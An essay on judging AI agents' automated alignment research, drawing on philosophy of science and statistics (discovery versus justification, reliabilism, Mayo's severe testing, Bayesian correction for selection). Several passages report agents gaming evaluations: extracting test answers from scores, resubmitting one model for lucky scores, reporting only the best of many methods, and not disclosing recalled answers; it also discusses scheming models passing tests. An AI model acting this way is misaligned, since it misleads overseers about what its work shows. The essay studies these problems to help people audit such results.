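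Collaboration between agents may add to the problem. In both of Anthropic's studies, agents could read one another's results and reuse one another's code, so one agent's mistake could end up in several methods.

Agents also tend to explore a narrower range of questions than people do, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without suggesting a different direction to each, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches and made much less progress. Giving each agent its own direction, even a vague one, prevented this, but it would not remove errors that come from the model they share.

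### Replies to the argument

One reply is to give agents only problems whose results can be measured well. Chen and colleagues chose theirs partly so that they could use benchmarks fixed in advance to judge whether a method worked. Such problems could cover a lot of useful research. Cotton-Barratt expects automated experiments to become plentiful before other kinds of automated alignment work, which makes it more valuable for people to specify what those experiments should measure.

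Choosing the benchmark is still a fuzzy judgement, and Cotton-Barratt thinks it will be harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that they didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Another reply is to break a fuzzy task into parts that people can check. In debate, for example, two AI agents argue over an answer, and a person may need to judge only one crucial point. Bowkis and colleagues think this is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but doubt it is enough. Some parts will remain matters of judgement, such as how much one experiment reveals about the next model. People also have to put the parts back together, and there is no good existing method for combining probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis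 and colleagues suggest testing new methods on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, to see whether a method leads the non-experts to the right answer.

Anthropic hopes that progress on well-measured problems will eventually help with fuzzy ones. If agents find weak-teacher methods that work across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work. This is a good reason to study the problem, but developers would still need a way to tell whether the training had worked on tasks they can't grade themselves.

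People could also protect themselves by trusting AI-generated results less, but the right discount depends on how many results there are. In the scheming example, a cautious reader might assume that a scheming model passes each test 80% of the time instead of half the time. After ten tests, this reader would put the chance of scheming at 2.6%, which is about right. After 20 tests, the estimate would be 0.3%, which is much too low. Agents can produce so many results that even a heavy discount on each one may not be enough unless the reader also limits their combined weight.

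### Deciding whether a score is enough

Before accepting a conclusion without looking at the investigation, a reader can ask whether there is a check that is practical to run on every result people intend to use, independent of the agent, and about the property the reader cares about. A check is independent if the agent can't influence it or extract the answers from it, which rules out a hidden test that the agent can query without limit. The right property depends on what the reader wants to know. A Lean proof is enough for someone who wants to know if a theorem is true, but it may not be for someone who wants to understand why.

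Whether a conclusion can be checked without looking at how it was reached can also depend on how strong the conclusion is. Suppose an agent reports that a training method raises a small model's scores on certain deception benchmarks. Anyone with the code can retrain the model and measure it again, so there is little need to trust the agent. If the agent reports that the method makes the model more honest, a held-out benchmark and a Petri audit are good evidence, but both are proxies, and a reader would want to know whether the training data imitated them. If the agent reports that a much more capable model trained in the same way is not scheming, nobody can check this directly, so the reader has to examine how the agent reached that conclusion and whether its evidence supports it.

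## Does the way a claim was found bear on whether it is justified?

Many twentieth-century philosophers of science would have objected to examining how an agent reached its conclusion. They distinguished the origin of a claim from its support, and held that only the support should affect what people believe. But most of what an auditor looks for in a trajectory is support for the conclusion, so this distinction is a weaker argument for scoring only answers than it may seem.

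### Where an idea comes from and what supports it

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He observed that scientists' actual thinking is vague, skips steps and rarely follows the rules of logic, and he left describing it to psychologists. He thought philosophers should study a "rational reconstruction", an orderly version of the reasoning that shows how the conclusion follows from its starting point. He had in mind something like a mathematician's published proof, which usually looks quite different from the way the mathematician found the theorem.

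Karl Popper made a similar distinction in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Discovery* quotes, he wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. The relevant questions, in his view, are whether the idea can be tested and whether it contradicts or depends on other statements.

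The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed by the fire and pictured a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream isn't evidence that benzene is a ring. But if benzene is a symmetrical ring of six carbon atoms, replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with chlorine should produce only one compound, and replacing two should produce exactly three. Chemists found just that, and their results support the ring structure regardless of how Kekulé thought of it.

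Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, mentions that sun worship inspired Kepler to put the sun at the centre of the earth's orbit. According to Nauta (1977), in *Context of discovery en context of justification*, the mathematician Ramanujan annoyed his colleagues by saying only that a goddess had inspired his theorems. Lean's kernel would still accept a valid proof of any of these theorems.

To accept or reject a claim because of an origin that has no bearing on its truth is to commit the genetic fallacy. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, gives examples of reasons that should carry no weight, such as disliking the politics of the scientist who proposed a hypothesis, or having a hangover when assessing it. It would be a similar mistake to dismiss a finding just because the agent first raised it in a muddled passage of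 reasoning.

### Several distinctions under one name

Philosophers disagree about what the distinction between discovery and justification separates. Aufrecht reports that Paul Hoyningen-Huene found seven versions of it in the literature in a 1987 paper. In one, discovery comes first and justification follows. Another assigns discovery to historians, psychologists and sociologists, and justification to philosophers. Others contrast empirical matters with logical ones, or influences from outside science with those inside it. Hoyningen-Huene later proposed a core that he thought everyone could accept, the difference between describing what happened and evaluating whether a claim deserves acceptance.

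The choice between versions of the discovery–justification distinction matters when the researcher is an agent. A control experiment supports a conclusion equally well whether the agent ran it in the first five minutes or the last. But a reader who draws the distinction by time might treat everything before the final answer as discovery and ignore it. On Hoyningen-Huene's version, the experiment can be both part of the history of the run and a reason to believe the result.

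Leplin (1987), in *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification*, counts both the origin of an idea and the ways in which people scrutinised and judged it as descriptive matters, because epistemology is concerned with the approval an idea is entitled to, whether or not it gets it. So when an agent writes that it has "ruled out" a rival explanation, it is reporting its own judgment, and a reader still has to ask whether the experiment justified that judgment.

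Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, doubts that versions of the distinction between discovery and justification share a common core, because Reichenbach's version doesn't fit the core Hoyningen-Huene proposed. Reichenbach identified the context of justification with the rational reconstruction, which has to keep the thinker's logical errors. Judging the reasoning is a separate, later task.

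Reichenbach's rule applies directly to the reports that agents write, which look very much like rational reconstructions because they are tidy, go step by step and address a reader. Under his rule, an agent may put its steps in a clearer order, but it may not leave out a failed experiment or repair a bad inference without saying so. A reader who has only the report can't tell whether the agent has done either.

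### Sorting an agent's steps

In the run where the agent discovered that a model favoured Anthropic researchers, it got the idea from a tool that made the model write the user's messages. The finding would be just as well justified if the idea had come from a lucky guess or a list of random companies. But the justification does depend partly on the agent's comparison with users from other labs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers add a stage between having an idea and validating it, which they call pursuit. With that addition, the steps of a typical run sort roughly as follows:

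| Step | Context | What a reader should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of a hypothesis | Discovery | Usually nothing |
| Deciding which hypotheses to pursue | Pursuit | Did the agent leave a serious rival untested? |
| Choosing tests | Justification | Would the result have been different if a rival were true? |
| Recording failures | Justification | How many attempts did the agent make, and what happened in each? |
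| Weighing rivals | Justification | Does the evidence favour this explanation over the others? |

The number of methods an agent tried is part of the evidence for its claim, so a record of failed attempts bears on whether the claim is justified. Suppose an agent tries 20 training methods that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective through luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 64%. If the agent reports only that one, its report will be identical to the report of an agent that tried a single method and succeeded, although the evidence is much weaker.

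If how a claim was found is separate from whether it is justified, agents can get their ideas anywhere, though they still have to test them well. This supports the advice from Anthropic's engineers not to insist on a fixed sequence of steps, at least while the agent is looking for something to test. Popper held that the logic of knowledge should examine the methods used in systematic tests of new ideas. In automated research those methods are in the trajectory and the code, so reading them is consistent with his view. An answer score can replace this reading only when the score is a good test of the claim.

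### Judging by consequences or by pedigree

Some philosophers and scientists used to think that a claim's origin could justify it. *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?* (Laudan, 1980) traces the move away from this view to an older dispute about how to justify scientific claims, which Aufrecht summarises. One side, the "generators", included Francis Bacon, Descartes, Leibniz and Newton. They thought scientists could establish a theory only by deriving it from observations in the right way. Bacon, for example, told investigators to collect facts in tables, evaluate the tables and refine the results with further experiments. They believed that following the right procedure both produced a claim and justified it. Popper later mocked this idea as proof by pedigree.

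The "consequentialists", a minority in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, took the other side. They justified a theory by comparing its consequences with observation. (The name is unrelated to the theory in ethics.) Nickles (1998), in *Discovery, logic of*, recounts that their approach was replacing the older one by the mid-nineteenth century, and that Popper and most of the logical positivists completed the change in the twentieth.

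Laudan gave two explanations for the disagreement and how it ended. One is that the two sides had different kinds of claim in mind. Rules could plausibly take someone from observations of several gases to the law that gases expand when heated, but it's much less plausible that they could lead to a complicated theory about things nobody can see. The other is that scientists' hopes for certainty faded. Everyone knew that passing tests could not prove a theory, because a theory nobody had thought of might make the same predictions. This was a serious objection to testing while scientists hoped for certainty, but it mattered much less once they accepted that their methods of derivation were fallible too.

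Both approaches survive in automated research. An answer score is consequentialist, since it measures what a method does when someone applies it. A lab that trusts a result because the agent followed an approved workflow is closer to Bacon. Laudan's explanations suggest that no workflow is likely to guarantee a deep theory of why models deceive people, and that test results can't exclude explanations that neither the agent nor its evaluators have considered.

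### When an origin is evidence

The distinction between discovery and justification came under attack after Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Salmon recalls in *The Appraisal of Theories* that Kuhn's rejection of the distinction shocked him so much that he stopped reading the book (Salmon, 1990). He later decided Kuhn was right that scientists constantly judge how plausible hypotheses are before testing them, and that science couldn't do without these judgements. If justification consists only of checking predictions, these judgements have to count as part of discovery, and the distinction starts to look wrong.

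Salmon kept the line by changing the account of justification. In Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, plausibility before the test is one of the quantities that anyone needs in order to work out how believable a hypothesis is afterwards. To compare two hypotheses, T₁ and T₂, in the light of evidence E:

P(T₁ given E) / P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E given T₁) / P(E given T₂)]

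The first ratio on the right compares how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand, and the second compares how strongly each predicted the evidence. Salmon argued that a hypothesis gets its prior plausibility from how often hypotheses of its kind have succeeded. For instance, a study linking saccharin to bladder cancer in rats made it more plausible that saccharin causes cancer in people, before anyone had direct evidence about people.

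The same reasoning applies to the source of a hypothesis, if the source has a record. Suppose two agents propose hypotheses about what causes a model to deceive users. Half of the first agent's past hypotheses were right, but only a tenth of the second's were. Each agent's new hypothesis passes a test that true hypotheses pass 90% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. The first agent's hypothesis is now 82% likely to be true, and the second's is 33% likely. Taking the agents' records into account isn't the genetic fallacy, because a record, unlike a snake or a hangover, is evidence of whether the hypothesis is true. More testing reduces the difference. If both hypotheses pass two more independent tests of the same kind, the probabilities rise to 99% and 91%.

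The difficulty is choosing the starting probabilities. Salmon wanted to base them on success rates, as Reichenbach had, but admitted that Reichenbach never made a convincing case for this. Many statisticians treat them as personal degrees of belief, but then the hangover could count too. As a compromise, Salmon let scientists use their judgement, as long as they draw on all their relevant experience and leave out irrelevant reactions. That is reasonable where people have relevant experience, but the researchers in the weak-teacher study were often wrong about which ideas would work. A low prior probability is a reason to ask for more tests before believing a hypothesis, but it may be a bad reason to refuse to test it.

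In *Beyond Divorce*, Nickles (1985) proposed another way to connect a claim's origins with its support. He wanted to revive a "generative" kind of justification, which depends on whether people *could* have generated the claim from what they already know. He accepted that the moment when someone first has an idea can be quite separate from its justification, and he didn't think a method of generating ideas needs any special power to confirm them. One of Salmon's examples shows what generative justification might look like. If gravity spreads evenly in all directions, it has to cover an ever larger sphere, whose surface grows with the square of the distance, so the force should weaken with the square of the distance. This argument supports the inverse-square law even if Newton first thought of it for some other reason.

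For an agent, this would mean that a remembered answer can still be supported. If an agent recalled from a paper that a certain attention head copies names, but also ran experiments from which anyone could reach the same conclusion, those experiments would still support the claim. A reader would have to check the experiments but wouldn't need to know where the agent first got the answer.

Generative justification is only as reliable as the premises of the derivation. The argument about gravity assumes that space obeys Euclid's geometry. Every competent physicist in Newton's time believed this, but general relativity later showed that it is only approximately true. Agents can easily produce fluent derivations from assumptions that nobody has checked. For deep theories, there may be no derivation, as Laudan's explanation of the older dispute implies. Testing the consequences is still necessary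 in both cases.

### What a reliable process adds

So far, a source's record has served as evidence about a hypothesis. Some philosophers go further and say that a belief is justified because it comes from a reliable source. This view is called reliabilism, and its classic statement is *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979). Alvin Goldman noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs and are mostly right. He concluded that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process behind it is, meaning how strongly that process tends to produce true beliefs.

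In one of his examples, a man called Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth because of thoroughly confused reasoning. Nelson isn't justified in believing it, even though it can't be false. A justified belief can also be false, because a reliable process sometimes produces errors.

Good reasoning can't be expected to give true conclusions from false premises, so Goldman set a separate standard for processes that start from other beliefs. The process must be conditionally reliable, meaning that its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are true, and the inputs must themselves be justified. An agent that reasons perfectly from a mislabelled dataset meets the first requirement but not the second, so an auditor has to check the data as well as the reasoning.

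A process can also be reliable for the wrong reason. Goldman imagined a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so wishful thinking is reliable there. He wasn't sure what to say about this case, but one of his suggestions was to count only how well a process does when nobody has arranged the environment to suit it. When agents in the weak-teacher study worked out test answers from their scores, their method was similar, since it was reliable only while the evaluator kept responding.

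Another problem is that people may hesitate to call a belief justified even if its source is reliable and nobody has rigged anything. The standard example is a clairvoyant whose beliefs are usually true, which *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) counts among the theory's main difficulties. An agent might similarly keep making correct predictions about how models will behave without running any experiments. Developers would be foolish to ignore the agent, but they would also want to know why it was right, because without an explanation they couldn't tell when its predictions were about to start failing.

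### The swamping problem

Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, sets out the swamping problem, so called because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. On the simplest form of reliabilism, knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process. But if a belief is already true, having a reliable source doesn't seem to make it more valuable. Knowledge would then be worth no more than a lucky true belief, a conclusion few people accept.

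The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig imagines two accurate web pages about chocolate in Waco, Texas. One lists places that sell it, and the other lists places that are likely to sell it. Someone who only wants chocolate gains nothing by replacing the first list with a list of places that both sell it and are likely to.

Goldman and Olsson argued in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009) that a reliable source makes further true beliefs more likely. Olsson explains that this depends on four conditions that usually hold. Similar problems tend to recur, the method used last time is usually still available, people tend to reuse a method that gave them no trouble, and a reliable method usually stays reliable.

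Olsson imagines a traveller who has to choose the right road at three junctions to reach the Greek city of Larissa. At the first junction, a local man gives the correct direction and offers to come along. If the man knows the way, he will probably be right at the other two junctions as well, but if he was guessing, the traveller may well go wrong later. The traveller therefore has reason to care whether the man knows the way, even though his first answer is the same in both cases.

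Joachim Horvath objected that using an unreliable method once need not make future true beliefs less likely. Suppose someone forms a true belief by asking an unreliable witness when she could have looked for herself. Her eyesight is as good as ever, so she seems just as likely to form true beliefs in future as if she had looked. Olsson replied that she is less likely to, because people tend to repeat what worked, so she will probably ask the witness again. This reply is convincing for someone with settled habits but weaker for someone who changes method whenever the problem changes, and which description fits has to be established case by case.

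Olsson concedes that, on this answer, reliability doesn't make the present belief any better. Reliability is valuable as an indicator of other true beliefs to come, much as a good medical test result indicates health without causing it.

This limit helps decide when a process audit is worth doing. If an answer key has already shown that a conclusion is right, an audit can't make it more right, so its value lies in what it reveals about the agent's next conclusions. The swamping problem assumes that the belief is true, so it doesn't arise when there is no answer key. Someone who has only the list of places likely to sell chocolate has good reason to ask how it was made.

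### Two agents with the same score

Imagine two agents that each answer 100 questions about what the parts of a language model do. Every question has four possible answers, and the correct one is in a published paper. Both agents get 80 right, one by running experiments and the other by remembering the papers.

Anyone who wanted only those answers could use either agent. The reciter's method is acceptable by Goldman's standard, since he counts memory among the reliable processes. But memory is only conditionally reliable, and the reciter repeats any mistake in the papers, such as the doubtful previous-token label in Pythia-160M, while a tester might notice it.

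Both agents then face 100 new questions that are just as hard but have no published answers. If the tester's experiments work as well as before, it will get about 80 right. The reciter has no answers to remember, and if it guesses it will get about 25 right. A reader who has seen only the agents' identical original scores, and thinks an agent is equally likely to be a tester or a reciter, should give a new answer about a 53% chance of being right (halfway between 80% and 25%). Learning which agent produced the answer would change that figure to 80% or 25%.

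Telling whether an agent discovered a claim or remembered it may be difficult, because an agent need not mention what it remembers. Claude, for example, did not mention that it remembered the indirect-object circuit. An agent that runs many experiments might still be reciting its conclusion from memory.

Horvath's objection also applies here. The reciter may be able to run experiments and may start doing so when its memory fails, in which case it could match or outperform the tester. Its first score can't show whether this would happen, because the reciter never had to experiment to get it. The tester's score carries over only if its methods stay reliable, and experiments that work on small models may not work on much more capable ones. Of the four conditions behind Goldman and Olsson's answer, continued reliability is probably the one that alignment researchers can least take for granted.

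### This run or this kind of run?

Only a type of run can be reliable, because a single run's conclusion is either right or wrong and so has no success rate. Goldman made the same point about beliefs, saying that only types of process have properties such as "producing truth 80% of the time". But this raises the generality problem, because every run belongs to many types, and those types can have very different success rates.

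Suppose the tester reports what a particular attention head does, and its run included a control comparison. Its past record might look like this:

| Group of past runs | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 80 of 100 |
| Runs about attention heads | 24 of 40 |
| Runs about attention heads with a control comparison | 18 of 20 |
| The same, in this particular model | 3 of 4 |

The new run belongs to all four groups, so its process could be 80%, 60%, 90% or 75% reliable, depending on which group we use. If someone describes the process so narrowly that only this run fits, its reliability is either 100% or 0%, and nobody knows which.

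Goldman recognised the problem and admitted he had no precise solution. He thought people ordinarily have fairly broad types of process in mind, and he suggested that a process should count only if it can take beliefs about any subject as input. That would rule out artificial processes such as believing whatever the Pope asserts. It would also rule out grouping an agent's runs by subject, which is a serious drawback because a reader would want to know whether an agent that is good at reducing sycophancy is poor at explaining circuits. Rabinowitz notes that nobody can assess a belief without identifying the process that produced it.

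A developer deciding how far to trust a report can settle for a good estimate, though a philosopher defining justification needs to know which type is the correct one. Narrower groups resemble the new run more closely but contain fewer cases. Three correct conclusions out of four is weak evidence, since an agent that is right 90% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one mistake in four runs. The group with 18 of 20 is probably the best guide here, because it is fairly specific and still has enough cases to be informative.

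But this depends on whether control comparisons really correlate with correct conclusions. Anyone who searches 100 runs for features that the successful ones share will find some, and a few of those will be shared by chance. To rely on the 90% figure, the developer would need to see the same pattern in runs that weren't used to choose the feature.

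## Is a conclusion better supported because it survived a severe test?

A reader deciding how far to trust an agent's report can consider the agent's past success rate and the severity of the test its claim passed. A test is severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. Severity can depend on what else the agent tried, so two reports with identical data may deserve different amounts of trust.

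### From Popper to error statistics

Popper held that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory. He called theories that survive such attempts "corroborated". Rubin (2025) writes in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy* that Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If a hypothesis gives a result a 90% chance and background knowledge gives it 10%, the ratio is 9. If background knowledge already gives the result an 80% chance, the ratio is only about 1.1, and a successful prediction provides little support. Popper also wanted crucial tests, in which an accepted rival theory predicts a different result.

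Popper refused to say that a corroborated theory is reliable. He thought corroboration described how a theory had done in tests so far and did not justify relying on the theory in future. Corroboration in this sense is little help to a developer deciding whether to use a training method.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo kept the idea of severity and dropped this restriction. In books from 1996 and 2018, she developed error statistics, which judges a claim by how often the method behind it would lead to mistakes. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) sets two conditions for a claim to pass a severe test. The data must fit the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce a worse fit if the claim were false.

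One example is a student who scores very high on a hard exam. If students who hadn't mastered the material would almost never score that high, her score is good evidence that she has mastered it. The exam's low error rate is therefore relevant to judging this student, as well as to how reliable the exam is over many students.

### Calculating severity

Suppose an agent measures an average effect, and the true effect is μ. The test is whether μ is above some reference value, usually zero. The measured average is x̄, and its standard error, SE, is the typical size of the chance error in it. If the errors follow a bell curve and the standard error is known, the severity with which the claim "μ is greater than μ₁" passes is:

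SEV(μ > μ₁) = P(X̄ ≤ x̄, if μ = μ₁) = Φ((x̄ − μ₁) / SE)

Here X̄ is the average that a repeat of the experiment would give, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula uses μ = μ₁ because, of all the true effects that would make the claim false, that one makes a result below x̄ least likely.

Now take an agent that reports that a training method cuts a model's deception rate by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2:

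| Claim about the true cut | Calculation | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 points | Φ(2) | 0.98 |
| More than 1 point | Φ(1.5) | 0.93 |
| More than 3 points | Φ(0.5) | 0.69 |
| More than 4 points | Φ(0) | 0.50 |
| More than 6 points | Φ(−1) | 0.16 |

If the method did nothing, about 98% of such experiments would show deception falling by less than 4 points, so the agent has good evidence that the method reduces deception. It has poor evidence that the reduction is more than 4 points, since a method that reduced deception by exactly 4 points would produce a result at least this good half the time. These figures describe how well the experiment tested each claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

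The same reasoning applies to claims that a method does no harm. Suppose the trained model also loses 1 point on a maths test, again with a standard error of 2. That is well within chance error, so the agent might report that the method does no damage. But the test would probably miss a small loss, so it can't show that there is none. The claim that the true loss is under 2 points passes with a severity of only 0.69, and the agent would have to weaken it to "under 5 points" to reach 0.98.

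All this assumes that the standard error is right, and it concerns only the measured deception rate. Mayo and Spanos warn against treating support for a statistical claim as support for a broader theory that would explain it, and "the method makes the model more honest" is such a broader claim.

### Twenty attempts and one report

Suppose instead that the agent tried 20 independent methods, each measured with the same standard error, and reported only the best. The report still gives a cut of 4 points and a standard error of 2. If none of the methods works, each has a 97.7% chance of showing a cut smaller than 4 points. The chance that all 20 do is 0.977²⁰, or about 0.63, so an agent with 20 useless methods would still have a cut of at least 4 points to report about 37% of the time. The severity of "more than 0 points" therefore falls from 0.98 to 0.63.

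The fall is steeper with more attempts:

| Independent methods tried | Severity of "more than 0 points" if the best shows a 4-point cut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.32 |
| 150 | 0.03 |

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried roughly 150 methods for each alignment failure, so it mattered that the researchers checked the winning methods on a benchmark nobody had used to choose them. But many of the methods were similar, and similar methods tend to succeed or fail together. A chance success is less likely among 20 near-copies of one method than among 20 independent methods, so the severity would be between 0.63 and 0.98.

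A reader who knows about the 20 attempts can ask for a stronger result. The best of 20 independent methods would need to show a cut of about 6.1 points to pass as severe a test as a single method that showed a cut of 4 points.

Searching through many possibilities doesn't always weaken a finding. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, describes searching a database for a match to a criminal's DNA. If the chance of a false match is one in a billion, the chance of finding any false match among a million people is only about one in a thousand. She also once identified the type of car that had dented her Camaro by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent. She used the dent both to find the hypothesis and to test it, but a dent of that shape was practically impossible without that kind of fin. Similarly, if an agent searched a million training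 documents for the source of a strange 40-word sentence that a model keeps repeating, an exact match would be convincing despite the size of the search.

### Why the agent's plans might not matter

Many statisticians deny that unreported attempts or plans can change what a given set of data shows. They accept the likelihood principle, according to which the evidence that observed data provide about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those data. Leonard Savage defended the principle in the 1960s, and James Berger and Robert Wolpert set it out at length in a 1988 monograph.

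Suppose two agents are testing whether a model deceives users less than half the time. One plans to run 12 conversations, and the other plans to stop after the third deceptive reply. Both get the same replies in the same order, with the third deceptive one in conversation 12.

An error statistician calculates a different error probability for each agent. If the true deception rate were 50%, the first agent would have a 7.3% chance of seeing three or fewer deceptive replies in 12 conversations. The second would have a 3.3% chance of needing 12 or more conversations to reach three. But if the rate is θ, the probability of this exact sequence is θ³(1 − θ)⁹ for both agents. This probability is 4.8 times higher at a rate of 25% than at a rate of 50%.

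The case for ignoring the plan is strong. The model's replies didn't depend on when the agent meant to stop. Calculating severity requires considering results that never occurred, and it seems odd that these should affect what the actual result means. An agent may also have had no settled plan, or changed it halfway through. The principle also follows from Bayes's theorem, in which data affect the relative probability of two hypotheses only through this ratio.

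Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who argued that the chance of getting misleading evidence matters when researchers plan a study but not when they interpret its results.

The most serious objection concerns an agent that keeps collecting data until it likes the result. Suppose a method does nothing, and an agent claims success if the measured effect is at least two standard errors above zero either halfway through or at the end. Its chance of a false claim is about 3.8%, compared with 2.3% if it checks only at the end. If it can keep collecting and checking without limit, it's certain to claim success eventually. Savage and his colleagues knew this and still held that the stopping rule was irrelevant to the evidence. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers has likewise written that a mathematical analysis contradicts the feeling that such stopping is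 cheating. Mayo replies that the analysis assumes a measure of evidence that doesn't depend on error rates.

Defenders of the principle have a partial answer. Suppose an agent fixes two precise hypotheses in advance, such as "no cut" and "a 4-point cut". If there is no cut, the chance that the data will ever favour the 4-point cut by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however long the agent keeps testing. Mayo points out that this limit holds only if one of the two hypotheses is true and both were fixed beforehand. It doesn't cover an agent that picks its hypothesis to fit the data.

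### How a Bayesian can allow for selection

Taken alone, the reported 4-point cut in deception is 7.4 times more probable if the method really has that effect than if it does nothing. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, stays the same when the reader learns that the agent tried 19 other methods. Mayo sees this as a serious flaw. But a Bayesian can account for how the agent chose its result by treating the observation as "the best of 20 results was 4 points".

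In most of the runs that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck. Suppose an agent does this 20 times, scoring is the only source of error, and the best score shows a 4-point cut in deception. If the method really cut deception by 4 points, about half the scores should have been higher than that, and the chance that none would be is about one in a million. If the method did nothing, a best score of around 4 would be unremarkable. With 20 submissions, a reported 4-point cut is about 46,000 times more probable if the method is useless than if it really cuts deception by 4 points.

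With 20 different methods, the answer depends on what the reader knew beforehand. Suppose the reader knows that one method in ten works, always producing a cut of exactly 4 points, and that the rest do nothing. A single planned experiment that shows a 4-point cut raises the probability that its method works from 10% to 45%. The probability is still 45% if the method was the best of 20, because the reader already knew how often methods succeed and so learns nothing about this method from the other results.

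Usually nobody knows what share of methods of a given type work. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that half of them work or that none do. If a single planned test gives a result of 4 points, the chance that the method works is 71%. If 4 points was the best of 20 results, the chance is only about 2%, because if half the methods worked, at least one would almost certainly have scored higher.

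So a Bayesian who is unsure of the success rate needs to know about the failed attempts as much as Mayo does. They still disagree when the rate is known, where severity falls to 0.63 but the Bayesian's probability stays at 45%. Mayo holds that selection makes the test worse at catching errors, however believable the hypothesis was initially. A Bayesian would answer that 45% of such reports will turn out to be right, and that this is what a reader wants to know. The Bayesian has the better answer when the success rate comes from a long and relevant record. For a new kind of training method, the rate is often a guess, so a measure of the test that doesn't rely on it is useful.

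### Is Mayo's severity the right kind?

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, agree that severe tests are valuable but argue that Mayo's definition neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. In one of their examples, water has a measured average temperature of 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average is above 153 has a severity of 0.16, whether the water is normally at 150 degrees or at 100. They think the normal temperature should matter. Mayo replies that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometer, and that 152 is poor evidence for "more than 153" in either case. Her answer seems right for this particular claim.

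Van Dongen and colleagues' point about specificity is harder to dismiss. The hypothesis that a method will cut deception by 4 points on questions about money and have no effect elsewhere could fail in many more ways than the hypothesis that it will help somewhat. If the specific prediction comes true, it seems to deserve more credit. Van Dongen and colleagues capture this with Bayes factors, which favour a hypothesis that made the observed result especially probable. Mayo replies that a hypothesis is risky only relative to a test, and that error probabilities already reflect this risk.

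Mayo in turn objects that Bayes factors may compare a hypothesis with too few alternatives. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite factor, although it barely tests the 90% figure. In the deception example, the 4-point result favours a 6-point cut over no cut by about 4.5 to 1, but a 4-point cut would fit better than either. Bayesians can avoid this problem by considering the whole range of possible effects, and Mayo accepts that she is objecting only to Bayes factor tests, not to Bayesian inference in general.

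Broad theories are a problem for severity too. In *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, Roberts (2013) examines whether an account that requires low error probabilities can deal with high-level theories. To calculate how severely the claim "this model is not scheming" has been tested, one would need to know how often a scheming model would pass the same tests, which nobody knows. Mayo holds that tests support only limited parts of a theory at any time. For example, the eclipse observations of 1919 tested whether the sun bends starlight by more than Newton's theory allowed, but physicists had no precise estimate of the amount until they used radio signals from quasars in the 1960s. In alignment, this would mean accepting some narrow claims about a model's behaviour while the claim that it isn't scheming remains poorly tested.

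### Does a plan made in advance help?

If unreported attempts reduce severity, readers need a way to find out about them. In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they have access to the data. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that this lets others judge how severely a study tested its claims, and Mayo agrees. The recorded plan helps readers notice when a researcher ran three tests and reported one, though it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true.

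Rubin disputes this. He argues that preregistration doesn't make a test more severe in Popper's sense, because that severity depends on how the evidence relates to the hypothesis and background knowledge, and a hidden search doesn't change those relationships. He adds that Popper relied on criticism from other scientists to deal with individual bias.

Rubin also denies that testing other hypotheses affects the error rate of the reported test. Suppose a researcher runs three tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports only the one that succeeds. An error statistician would say the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, and would lower the minimum severity from 0.95 to 0.86. Rubin keeps it at 0.95, because the reported claim concerns one hypothesis and the other two tests have no logical bearing on it.

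This directly challenges the example of 20 methods. Rubin is right that if method 7 does nothing, its own chance of showing a 4-point cut is 2.3%, whatever happens to the other 19. That is the relevant figure for someone who had decided beforehand to ask about method 7. But a developer who plans to adopt whichever method the agent recommends would have been offered method 12 if it had come out best. If none of the methods works, this developer will still be offered one that shows a cut of at least 4 points 37% of the time. Since people usually read an agent's report to find out which method to use, 37% is normally the relevant figure.

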